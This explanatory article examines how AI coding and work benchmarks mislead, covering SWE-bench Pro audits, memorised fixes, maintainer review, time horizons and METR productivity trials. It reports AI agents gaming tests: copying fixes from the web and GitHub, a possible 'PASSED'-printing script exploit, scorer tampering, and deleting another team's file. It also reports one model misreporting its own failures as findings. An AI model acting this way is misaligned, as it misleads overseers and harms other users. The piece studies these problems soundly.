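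| Estimate | Broken tasks | Sound tasks | Broken tasks passed, at least | Points of the 80.3%, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-assisted review | 200 | 531 | 56 | 7.7 |
| OpenAI's overall figure (30%) | 219 | 512 | 75 | 10.3 |
| Engineers | 249 | 482 | 105 | 14.4 |

The audit is compatible with any pass rate on sound tasks from 72% to 100%. The rate is 100% if the model passed all 512 sound tasks, and 72% if it passed all 219 broken tasks and therefore only 368 sound ones. Subtracting the 10 points and concluding that the model's real score is 70% would be a mistake.

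The 10 points don't prove that the model cheated, either. Some of the "broken" tasks have tests that check too little, and a model can pass those with a good patch. The engineers chose this as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agent-assisted review chose it for 4.1%. Without these tasks, about 4 or 5 points still have to come from tasks that tend to reject correct work. A model might pass such a task by guessing a name from the project's naming conventions, remembering the fix or looking it up, and telling which would require the records of individual runs.

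The best score rose by 57 points. By the same arithmetic, broken tasks could explain at most 30 of those points, and only if models had gone from failing every broken task to passing every one. At least 27 points therefore came from sound tasks, though some of those could still reflect answers that the models remembered or looked up.

OpenAI had something to gain from the retraction. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, GPT-5.5 in Codex had scored 31 points on SWE-bench Pro in Artificial Analysis's coding index, compared with 64 to 84 on the index's other tests. Artificial Analysis had already replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in June because some models were copying fixes from the projects' edit history. That change alone raised GPT-5.5's overall score from 65 to 76 and put it ahead of Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis's *Coding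 Agent Index Methodology* now lists neither test.

### What happened when engineers repaired it

Scale AI, which created SWE-bench Pro, has since confirmed that the benchmark had serious problems. Dan and colleagues, who work at Scale AI and Reflection AI, repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. These tasks make up 66% of the benchmark, more than twice OpenAI's estimate, but the two figures are not directly comparable. For 223 of the repaired tasks, the only specific change was to the grading files, often so that the grader ran just the relevant tests instead of a project's whole suite. The other 257 repaired or discarded tasks make up 35% of the benchmark, close to the 34.1% that OpenAI's engineers judged broken.

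If a hidden test demanded something that the prompt didn't state, the repairers added it to the prompt and never changed the test to fit. If the test itself was at fault, they usually discarded the task. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, then had to solve the task from the new prompt alone. The repairers also blocked internet access during the run and graded each patch on a fresh copy of the project. In the original set-up, an agent could get full marks by replacing the Python program with a script that printed "PASSED".

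On the 642 remaining tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4%, Fable 5.1 99.1% and GPT-6 Astra 96.9%. Faults in the benchmark had therefore hidden how close the best models were to solving it, even while other faults inflated scores. The repair may favour some models slightly, because part of it started from the failures of Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, which made faults that hurt only other models easier to miss. But Fable 5.1, which was not one of those two, did almost as well as Opus 5, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 95.5%. A bigger concern is that the tasks still come from public projects, and closing the network does not stop a model from using what it memorized in training.

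The repaired benchmark is now too easy to distinguish the leading models. Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 are two tasks apart. It still separates weaker models, especially on a set of 51 hard tasks, where scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%.

### How much cheating adds to a score

Jain had an AI auditor read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro. In 63% of its successes, the model had retrieved the known fix, usually from the web. These successes account for about 55 of its 87.1 points, yet its score fell by only 14 points when Cursor restricted access to the web and the edit history. In roughly three-quarters of these cases, the model could apparently have solved the task without retrieving the fix. Dan and colleagues found much the same with another model, which had copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model still solved 237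 of those 351 tasks.

The share of runs with cheating is a poor measure of how much cheating inflates a score. VentureBeat reported in May 2026 that Datacurve, which makes DeepSWE, had marked as cheated more than 12% of the Claude Opus 4.6 runs it reviewed on SWE-bench Pro. Yet Jain found that the same model's score changed by less than a point when it could not access the answers.

Cheating matters more for claims about progress, because newer models cheated more. On the multilingual version of SWE-bench, with both models at maximum effort, Opus 4.8 beat Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points with open access (91.2% vs. 76.3%) but by only 6.0 points with restricted access (82.0% vs. 76.1%). Restricting access therefore removed more than half of the apparent gain. Some of that may be a loss of legitimate help, since programmers also look things up, and Jain notes that the size of the gap between open and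 restricted scores depends on the instructions the agent gets. Cursor's own Composer 2.5 had the largest such gap on SWE-bench Pro, nearly 21 points, so the study did little to promote the company.

The most systematic comparison of cheating by different developers' agents is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and reports the share of runs in which they cheat. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), cheating covers tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using.

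| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), so the order near the top is uncertain, but the gap between top and bottom is too large to be chance. The rates describe how a model tends to behave in Gray Swan's scenarios, and nobody can convert them into a correction for a coding score. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the worst in the table, still solved 94.9% of the repaired SWE-bench Pro tasks without internet access. A high rate is a good reason to ask how the developer policed its tests. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

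### Footnotes and private tests

Developers have begun to acknowledge some of these flaws, and Ganhotra cites two launches in 2026. OpenAI put an asterisk on GPT-5.5's SWE-bench Pro score and explained that "labs have noted evidence of memorization". Anthropic disclosed in a footnote for Claude Opus 4.7 that its screens for memorisation had flagged some problems in three versions of SWE-bench. Ganhotra objects that the companies still report the scores.

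Developers have continued to report SWE-bench Pro scores since OpenAI's retraction. In September 2026, the software vendor Morph listed a developer-reported score of 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5. If 30% of the tasks are broken, at least 19.9 of those points come from broken tasks. A footnote acknowledging memorisation doesn't help readers much unless it gives the number of flagged tasks and the score without them. It needs these figures for both the old and new models, because memorisation inflates a gain only if the new model remembers more.

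Companies can avoid public answers by writing their own tests. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on a benchmark called "Expert-SWE (Internal)", up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. Ganhotra notes that the announcement didn't describe the tasks, identify who had vetted them, or include results for other companies' models. Anthropic and Cursor have also published scores on internal tests.

There are good reasons to keep tests private. Jain prefers tasks from non-public projects because agents can then use the internet as they would at work, with no published fix to find. Gray Swan also keeps its test items private. But outsiders can't look for a missing requirement in a prompt they can't see, and SWE-bench Verified had faults in at least 82 tasks even after three experts reviewed each one. There is no reason to expect fewer faults in a benchmark that only one company has examined. To an outsider,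 a 4.6-point gain on Expert-SWE is evidence of little more than that OpenAI's newer model does better on something OpenAI cares about.

### No score without an audit trail

Ganhotra proposes a simple norm, "no leaderboard without an audit trail", and wants it to apply to internal benchmarks as well. Next to a score, the publisher would report:

- how people reviewed the benchmark, and which tasks they removed
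- which unstated names, formats or behaviours the tests require
- what the publisher did to prevent and detect leaked answers
- a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark, if there is one
- how much uncertainty remains.

Liu's proposals would extend this to the grading software. A publisher would state the software's version and the share of runs it graded. If the publisher later regraded old runs with a new version, it would publish every result that changed. Liu found regrades that had lowered scores by 59 to 82 points because the software misread four files without giving an error message.

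Neither of OpenAI's audits meets Ganhotra's standard, because OpenAI published its conclusions but not its verdict on each task. Without those verdicts, nobody else can calculate a model's score on the sound tasks or narrow the range of 72% to 100% for the model that scored 80.3%. Other researchers also can't check the verdicts, even though OpenAI's two reviews of the same 286 tasks differed by 49.

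However, a detailed audit can leak answers. If an auditor explains that the pylint tests require a function called `get_annotation`, any future model trained on that explanation can learn how to pass. OpenAI's February article includes that name, along with the complete fixes for several other tasks. OpenAI advises benchmark makers to put their data behind a password. It also advises them to include canary strings, unique markers that let developers filter a document out of their training data, but these work only if developers do the filtering.

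The risk depends on how much is already public. *AgentSeal*, an audit of public information about SWE-bench Pro, found that the projects' current public code contains the reference fix for about three-quarters of the tasks, and that the hidden test code is visible for about a fifth. Publishing a verdict on each task in such a benchmark reveals little that a model couldn't find elsewhere, but a detailed explanation could ruin a task in a private benchmark.

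A publisher can reduce the risk by releasing only the task's number, a category such as "tests too strict", and each model's result on the task. Anyone can then recalculate the scores without getting a hint of what the strict test requires. The publisher could give the explanations to an outside auditor. Repairing the prompt is even better where possible, because once every model can read the requirement, remembering it gives no advantage.

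Audits of this kind are affordable for the companies that publish the scores. Twenty-three engineers spent a total of 404 hours on SWE-bench Pro V2. At $100 an hour, their time would cost about $40,000, roughly the cost of running GPT-6 Astra once through the ARC-AGI-3 games at high effort in the Standard harness.

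## Checking whether passing work is usable

A patch that passes sound tests probably works, but the project's maintainers may still reject it if the code is hard to read, breaks the project's conventions or changes unrelated parts. A report of a task-level effect therefore needs to include the share of outputs that such reviewers would accept and a rough estimate of how long the rest would take to fix. The most direct evidence on acceptance is METR's March 2026 study of SWE-bench Verified.

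### What maintainers accepted

METR recruited four active maintainers of Python projects in the benchmark: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written code changes covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The changes came from five models, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. All but 31 of the changes had passed the benchmark's tests.

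The maintainers reviewed the changes on GitHub, much as they would any contribution, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They accepted each change or requested revisions, gave the main reason for any rejection, and estimated how close the change was to something they would merge. The researchers told them to ignore missing tests because nobody had asked the models to write any. This made the review a little easier to pass.

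Reviewers can be strict or inconsistent, so the maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human-written changes, mixed in with the others. The projects had merged all 47, but the maintainers accepted only 68%. The researchers divided each model's acceptance rate by this baseline. For example, a model with 34% of its changes accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%.

On this adjusted scale, acceptance was on average 24 percentage points below the automated score, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap is 35 points. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. The adjusted rate is fairer to the models because it allows for the reviewers' strictness, but the unadjusted rate is closer to what a developer would experience when submitting the patch. The 68% baseline comes from only 47 changes, so it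 has a standard error of about 7 points, which METR leaves out of its margins. If the true figure were 75%, every adjusted score would be about a tenth lower.

The researchers also assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the tests. They checked this on 27 tasks and found one where the tests had rejected a valid solution. OpenAI's audit found overly strict tests much more often among the tasks its model kept failing, so the assumption may have made the models look slightly worse than they were.

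The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting changes that had passed:

- **Code quality:** the code was verbose or ignored the project's standards.
- **Damage elsewhere:** the change fixed the issue but broke other code.
- **Core functionality:** the change didn't properly fix the reported problem, although the tests passed.

The mix of reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more passing changes that didn't fix the problem. They accepted few additional changes from Claude Opus 4, but many tasks moved from failing the tests to being rejected only for code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models. An acceptance rate alone would hide most of Opus 4's progress, since a developer can usually fix poor style faster than a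 wrong solution.

The study provides only weak evidence that acceptance is falling further behind automated scores. Automated scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance, but the standard error was 5.5 points. Among only the models that had led the benchmark at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than the automated score.

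METR is also cautious about applying its main result elsewhere. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, and all the models ran in the same harness. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a change after review. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automated checks, and they may have recognised some of the human-written changes. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the quality problems. So readers shouldn't simply halve a 2026 model's score. A developer that wants to claim that its new model produces usable work needs to repeat the review with that model.

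### What acceptance does to the time saved

Acceptance affects whether delegating a task saves any time. Take the company that announced that Model B solves 80% of coding tasks, up from 60%. Suppose, for illustration, that a typical task takes a developer 60 minutes by hand, while delegating it takes her 10 minutes to write the request and 15 minutes to review the result. If the result is unusable, she discards it and does the task herself.

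If *p* is the share of outputs she can use, the expected time per task in minutes is:

10 + 15 + (1 − *p*) × 60

If every passing output is usable, a task takes 25 + 0.4 × 60 = 49 minutes with the old model and 25 + 0.2 × 60 = 37 minutes with Model B. But if she can use only half of the passing outputs, *p* falls to 30% for the old model and 40% for Model B. The expected times then rise to 67 and 61 minutes, so delegation saves no time with either model. She breaks even when about 42% of all outputs are usable.

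If she can repair a failed output in 20 minutes instead of starting again, Model B's expected time drops from 61 minutes to 25 + 0.6 × 20 = 37 minutes.

| Assumption | Old model | Model B | Saved by the upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| All passing outputs are usable; she redoes failures by hand | 49 min | 37 min | 12 min |
| Half of passing outputs are usable; she redoes failures by hand | 67 min | 61 min | 6 min |
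| Half of passing outputs are usable; she repairs failures in 20 minutes | 39 min | 37 min | 2 min |

The same 20-point benchmark gain saves her 12, 6 or 2 minutes. In the last row, delegation is clearly worthwhile, but the upgrade hardly matters because the old model's failures were also quick to repair. A company could truthfully advertise that Model B saves 23 minutes per task in that case, but the old model already saved almost all of that time.

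The formula assumes that the developer notices every fault during her 15-minute review and can do something else while the model works. A fault that reaches customers could do harm that far outweighs the hour she was trying to save.

### Time horizons

Longer tasks leave more time to save, but models also fail at them more often. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. For most tasks, METR pays professionals to do the work and averages the times of the successful attempts. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures how difficult a task the model can handle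 rather than the model's own working time, which is usually several times shorter than a person's.

The 80% horizon is far shorter than the 50% horizon. The LessWrong post *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The fitted curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length, so multiplying the length by a given factor always divides the odds of success by the same amount. From 25 minutes to 2 hours 17 minutes, the length grows about 5.5 times and the odds fall from 4:1 to 1:1. Multiplying the length by 5.5 again, to about 12.5 hours, would reduce the odds to 1:4, or a 20% chance of success.

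The curve falls this gradually because length is only a rough guide to how hard a task is for a model. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. For GPT-5 to succeed 80% of the time, the tasks have to be short enough that it always fails on only a few of them.

A buyer should use the success rate that fits how serious a failure would be. Suppose specifying and reviewing take the same share of the time as in the example above, so that a task that takes a developer 2 hours 17 minutes by hand needs 57 minutes of her attention when delegated. With a 50% chance of success, delegation would take 126 minutes on average and save only 11 minutes. If she could use only half of the successful outputs, delegation would take 160 minutes on average, longer than doing the task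 by hand.

It also matters whose time the horizon refers to. The professionals who set the human times were new to each task, and METR compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points to a small comparison on issues from METR's own code, where the regular maintainers worked 5 to 18 times faster than the paid newcomers. At that rate, GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes would correspond to between 8 and 27 minutes of a maintainer's work. Witkin also objects that there were only about three human times per task, mostly from people in the researchers' professional network, and that hourly pay rewarded slow work. (They could earn bonuses for speed.)

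He concludes that nobody can draw meaningful conclusions from the benchmark, which goes too far. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The only bias ErnestScribbler couldn't test, that stronger professionals had done the harder tasks, could also affect the doubling time. The trend is therefore better supported than any single model's horizon in hours.

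Horizons are especially uncertain for the strongest models, because estimating them requires tasks that the models fail. METR (2026) enlarged its set to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 took people eight hours or longer. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. A METR researcher told Lee that adding or removing a single task could move the estimate to 8 or 20 hours.

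Reporting only how many times longer a model's time horizon has become can also mislead. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for models than tasks that take 2 minutes, but that difficulty does increase with length beyond 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. A release that claims "ten times longer tasks" should also give the two lengths.

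### Longer tasks and tasks without a quick check

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the researchers added tasks that they estimate would take people far longer than the original ones. They found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding.

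The update also includes work that a computer can't score. In one task, according to Newsroom America, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Training by trial and error works best where software can check the answer, which helps explain why models are better at code than at choosing a research direction.

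The two tasks suggest that a long horizon on checkable tasks is weak evidence of how a model would handle a week spent deciding what to build, though they can't show that judgement is out of reach for AI. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap in real work is very large. He estimates that, at 80% success, the horizons in OpenAI's and Google's data on their own internal work are 33 and 41 times shorter than estimates for the same models based on METR's chart. The chart-based estimates are extrapolated from other benchmark scores, so the exact ratios are doubtful, but differences in method would have to be enormous to explain the whole gap.

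### Professional work outside software

The Remote Labor Index applies a client's standard to many kinds of work. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the benchmark has 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis, which originally took professionals more than 6,000 hours. One project is to make a new 3D model of a client's engagement ring with a differently cut stone. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects where they judge the AI's to be at least as good.

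The results in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from July 2026, predate Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra:

| Model | Automation rate, human evaluators | Automation rate, AI judge | Budget limit per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | – | $150 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% | $50 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% | $50 |

Each model had up to 24 hours per project, a high effort setting, a graphics processor when needed and a desktop with more than 30 professional applications. A second agent criticised the work as a demanding client might, and the first agent revised it until the critic approved it or the budget ran out. Fable 5 had a larger budget because its tokens cost more.

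The best rate was 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025, so progress has been fast. However, the Center for AI Safety notes that it ran the new models in a stronger harness, and it found that the critic improved results. The previous leader, Opus 4.6, had scored 4.2% in a different harness. The new models' gains over it therefore reflect both better models and a better harness, and separating the two would require rerunning Opus 4.6 in the new harness.

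A release should also state how many projects its rate covers. In July, The Decoder reported 16.1% for Fable 5. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, explains that this figure covered only 218 of the 240 projects because US export controls had interrupted the test. If Fable 5 had failed the other 22, its rate would have been 14.6%. Its current rate is 15.8%, or 38 of 240 projects.

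The AI judge in the table was an agent that opened both versions of the work and decided whether a client would accept the AI's. The Center for AI Safety had tuned it to match the human evaluators' average on older models, but it gave the two new models acceptance rates more than twice as high as the human evaluators did. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and untextured. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and current agents are weak at operating 3D software. The new models' work had also passed an AI critic, which may have made it more convincing to an AI judge. A company that uses AI graders for professional work can report which model did better, but it shouldn't present the score as the share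 of work that clients would accept.

The same caution applies to GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks with expert graders. The Center for AI Safety cites OpenAI's finding that GDPval's automated grader agrees with experts about five percentage points less often than experts agree with each other. Anyone reporting a GDPval score should therefore state whether it came from experts or the automated grader. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents. They expect models with higher scores to be more useful, but the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for a high score to show that AI can do a whole job.

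Time horizons don't carry over to this kind of work. On the Remote Labor Index, success rates don't fall as projects get longer. Models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, yet they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) found steadier progress, with capability mostly rising gradually across many tasks at once. It used more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI output on over 6,000 job tasks. But the study included only text-based tasks that a language model can address, so its result doesn't cover ring designs or music. A claim about "professional work" therefore needs to name the kinds of work it covers.

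Partial scores can make work look better than it is, even when people set the standard. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), staff at Epoch AI tested models on their regular work, such as planning research and designing graphics. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the criteria on average, but a manager would have rejected or returned the work on every task. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

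Hong and colleagues removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing the task keeps the test difficult, but the 65% then describes only work that AI can't yet take over. A buyer would want to see the chart task in the results, since it is the one where the model already saves time.

### What to put in a task-level table

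A table of task-level effects should have a separate row or column for each kind of task. For each kind, it should give:

- the number of tasks and where they came from
- the time they take by hand, and whether the people timed already knew the project
- the automated pass rate and the share accepted without changes, for the old and new models
- who judged the work, whether they knew its source, and how often they accepted human work
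- the time a user needs to specify, review and repair an output
- the test conditions, including feedback between attempts and the cost per task.

Some releases already report running time. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 at roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. These are simulated model running times, so they help users estimate how long they will wait but not how much working time they will save.

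The core of such a table for Model B might look like this, again with illustrative numbers. Arrows point from the old model's figures to Model B's.

| | Short bug fixes | Changes across several files |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 60 | 40 |
| Passed the hidden tests | 45 → 54 | 15 → 26 |
| Accepted without changes | 26 → 32 | 4 → 8 |
| Time by hand | 40 min | 90 min |
| Time to specify and review | 15 min | 40 min |
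| Expected time if delegated, with failures redone by hand | 38 → 34 min | 121 → 112 min |

As before, Model B passes 80 of the 100 tasks, reviewers accept 40, and the average task takes 60 minutes by hand. But delegating everything to Model B now takes 65 minutes per task, rather than 61 in the earlier calculation, because more of the failures are on longer tasks. If the developer delegates only the short bug fixes, she saves about 6 minutes on each. She can do the larger changes faster herself, even though Model B's pass rate improved more on those than on the bug fixes.

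## Measuring what users gain

A task-level table estimates what a developer could save by delegating a task to Model B. To measure a user-level effect, researchers have to observe people working and compare what they get done with what they would have done without AI. They can't observe both, because a developer can do a given task for the first time only once. Instead, they compare similar tasks or similar people. The most reliable method is usually a randomised trial, which assigns the AI to tasks or people by chance so that the groups are otherwise comparable.

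### Choices in setting up a trial

A trial can randomise tasks or people. If each of a developer's tasks is randomly assigned to be done with or without AI, she serves as her own comparison, and even a small trial can detect a moderate effect. But she chooses which tasks to submit, and she may withhold the ones she would hate to do without AI. Withheld tasks matter less if the trial randomises people, so that each participant uses AI for every task or for none. Such a trial needs more people for the same precision, and those who most dislike working without AI may refuse to join.

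The tasks can be fixed or self-chosen. Fixed tasks are easy to compare but may not resemble anyone's job. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) makes this criticism of an earlier trial that found a 56% speed-up. Participants in that trial built a very basic web server, a task that probably resembles much of what the AI saw in training. Self-chosen tasks are real work, but the participants decide which ones the researchers see.

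Researchers can measure gains in time, quantity or value. Quantity is the easiest to measure but can be badly misleading. In the trial by Becker and colleagues, developers produced 47% more lines of code, relative to the expected length of the task, when they could use AI. Counting lines would have shown a large gain, even though the developers took longer to finish. Measuring time avoids this problem if the researchers define the task before randomly assigning whether AI is allowed, but it doesn't show whether the task was worth doing.

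Finally, researchers can measure the outcome or ask people to estimate it. Estimates are easy to collect, and for some questions they are the only evidence available. METR's first developer trial collected both measurements and estimates.

### The trial of early-2025 tools

METR recruited 16 experienced developers from large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and it had 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then assigned each task to one condition. When the developers could use AI, they mostly worked with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI. They recorded their screens, sent the finished code through the project's normal review and logged their total time, including revisions. The effect is

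S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

so a positive value means that tasks took longer with AI.

Over 246 tasks, AI increased the time developers took by 19% (S), with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. A task that would take 60 minutes without AI took about 71 minutes with it. Before the trial, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%, which would be 48 minutes in this example. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted cuts of 39% and 38%, respectively. The developers could tell long tasks from short ones reasonably well, so their error was mainly in estimating the effect of AI.

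The 19% figure is adjusted for task difficulty. In the raw averages, tasks with AI took 34% longer, but by chance they were also slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts. Anyone who reports a trial this small should say whether the figure is adjusted for such differences.

Becker and colleagues looked at 20 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five: the developers were too optimistic about AI, they already knew their code very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the project. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. The slowdown was greater on tasks the developers knew better. The study had 16 developers, too few to establish how much each factor contributed.

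In a blog post that shares the paper's title, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, the programmer Willison suspects that AI tools have a steep learning curve. More than half of the participants had never used Cursor. A quarter of participants were faster with AI, including the only one with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience. Nate Rush, a co-author of the paper, replied that earlier trials had found gains among people with no more experience of their tools. He also pointed out that heavy users of AI might get worse at working without it, which would raise the measured gain even if the AI helped no more than before. Willison could still be right about skills that take hundreds of hours to learn, because the trial was too short to test that.

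The 19% figure is outdated because the tools in the trial are several generations old. The 39-point gap between what the developers believed and what the trial measured is still a good reason to distrust self-reports.

### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, after many developers had started using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. It published the results in February 2026. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined. Together they worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects.

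| Developers | Time with AI, compared with no AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| Follow-up, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Follow-up, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR's summary describes the second result as "a speedup of -18%", which readers could mistake for a slowdown. Stating the direction in words is safer. Both new intervals include zero, so the trial alone doesn't establish that AI saved time.

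METR nevertheless thinks that the developers probably were faster with AI, and that its estimates are probably too low. The reason is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the tasks or people in a study differ systematically from those left out. It entered the trial at several points:

1. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. The trial therefore missed people with the highest expectations of it.
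2. Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20.
3. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if the coin toss ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people tend to abandon the longest tasks, the average time without AI looks shorter than it should.
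4. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it more costly for developers to give up a tool that they believed saved them time.

Randomly assigning tasks to be done with or without AI makes the comparison fair only among the tasks a developer submits, so it doesn't correct for the ones she holds back. Suppose she has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI halves the time on five of them and makes no difference on the other five, so it cuts her total time from 20 hours to 15, or by 25%. If she holds back four of the five tasks on which AI helps, the six she submits would take 12 hours by hand and 11 with AI, and even a perfectly run trial would measure a saving of only about 8%.

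Two other problems make the result unreliable, though they don't clearly make it too low. Developers who ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, found it hard to say how long a task had taken. Some also produced work of different quality with AI, writing more or fewer tests, for example, so the work done with and without AI wasn't always equivalent.

The missing tasks matter more if the effect varies widely. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the published data and found a 6% speed-up overall. On tasks where the developer had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, the speed-up was 12%, compared with 5% on the others. The developer who gained most was an estimated 25% faster. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled the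 most favourable ones in the data. This raised the overall estimate to 20%.

The true speed-up could be larger than that figure. TFD chose assumptions that favoured a large speed-up, but it could only use effects that appeared in the data, which may omit savings as large as the 90% on the task that takes 2 hours instead of 20. METR believes only a minority of developers and tasks are missing, though, which limits the bias. An accurate report of the returning developers' result would be that ten experienced developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more, on tasks they were willing to do without it.

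### Comparing a new model with an old one

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a research note from late November 2026, describes a pilot that compared two AI models, so no one had to work without AI. The pilot randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Every participant had eight hours of active working time to shorten the running time of the same script, which fine-tunes an AI model (gives an existing model further training). Participants with Fable 5 needed roughly 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

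This design suits a release announcement, since most customers already have an AI model and want to know what the upgrade adds. Participants also couldn't hold back tasks, because METR set the task. But the 1.8 doesn't measure what either model adds for someone with no AI. It also comes from a single task with a clear numerical target, where attempts are easy to check.

The 1.8 also measures how much faster people reached a given result. It doesn't mean they got 1.8 times as much done in eight hours, because a script usually becomes harder to speed up once the easy improvements are gone. The recorded times included only active human work, so the figure doesn't show how much sooner someone would finish if they had to wait for the model.

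### What people say they gain

Surveys cost less and reach many more users. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 software engineers, researchers, academics, founders and other technical workers how much they gained from AI, and published the results in May. The median respondent reported a threefold increase in speed. On three questions about the value of their work, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. One of these questions asked how many months it would have taken to deliver equally valuable work without AI.

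Speed and value differ mainly because people change what they do when some tasks become quicker. METR gives the example of an academic who uses AI to make a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Suppose she spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week on it and does her other work as before. Without AI, the same work would take 156 hours, with 36 for her other work and 120 for the website, so her speed gain is 156/40, or 3.9 times.

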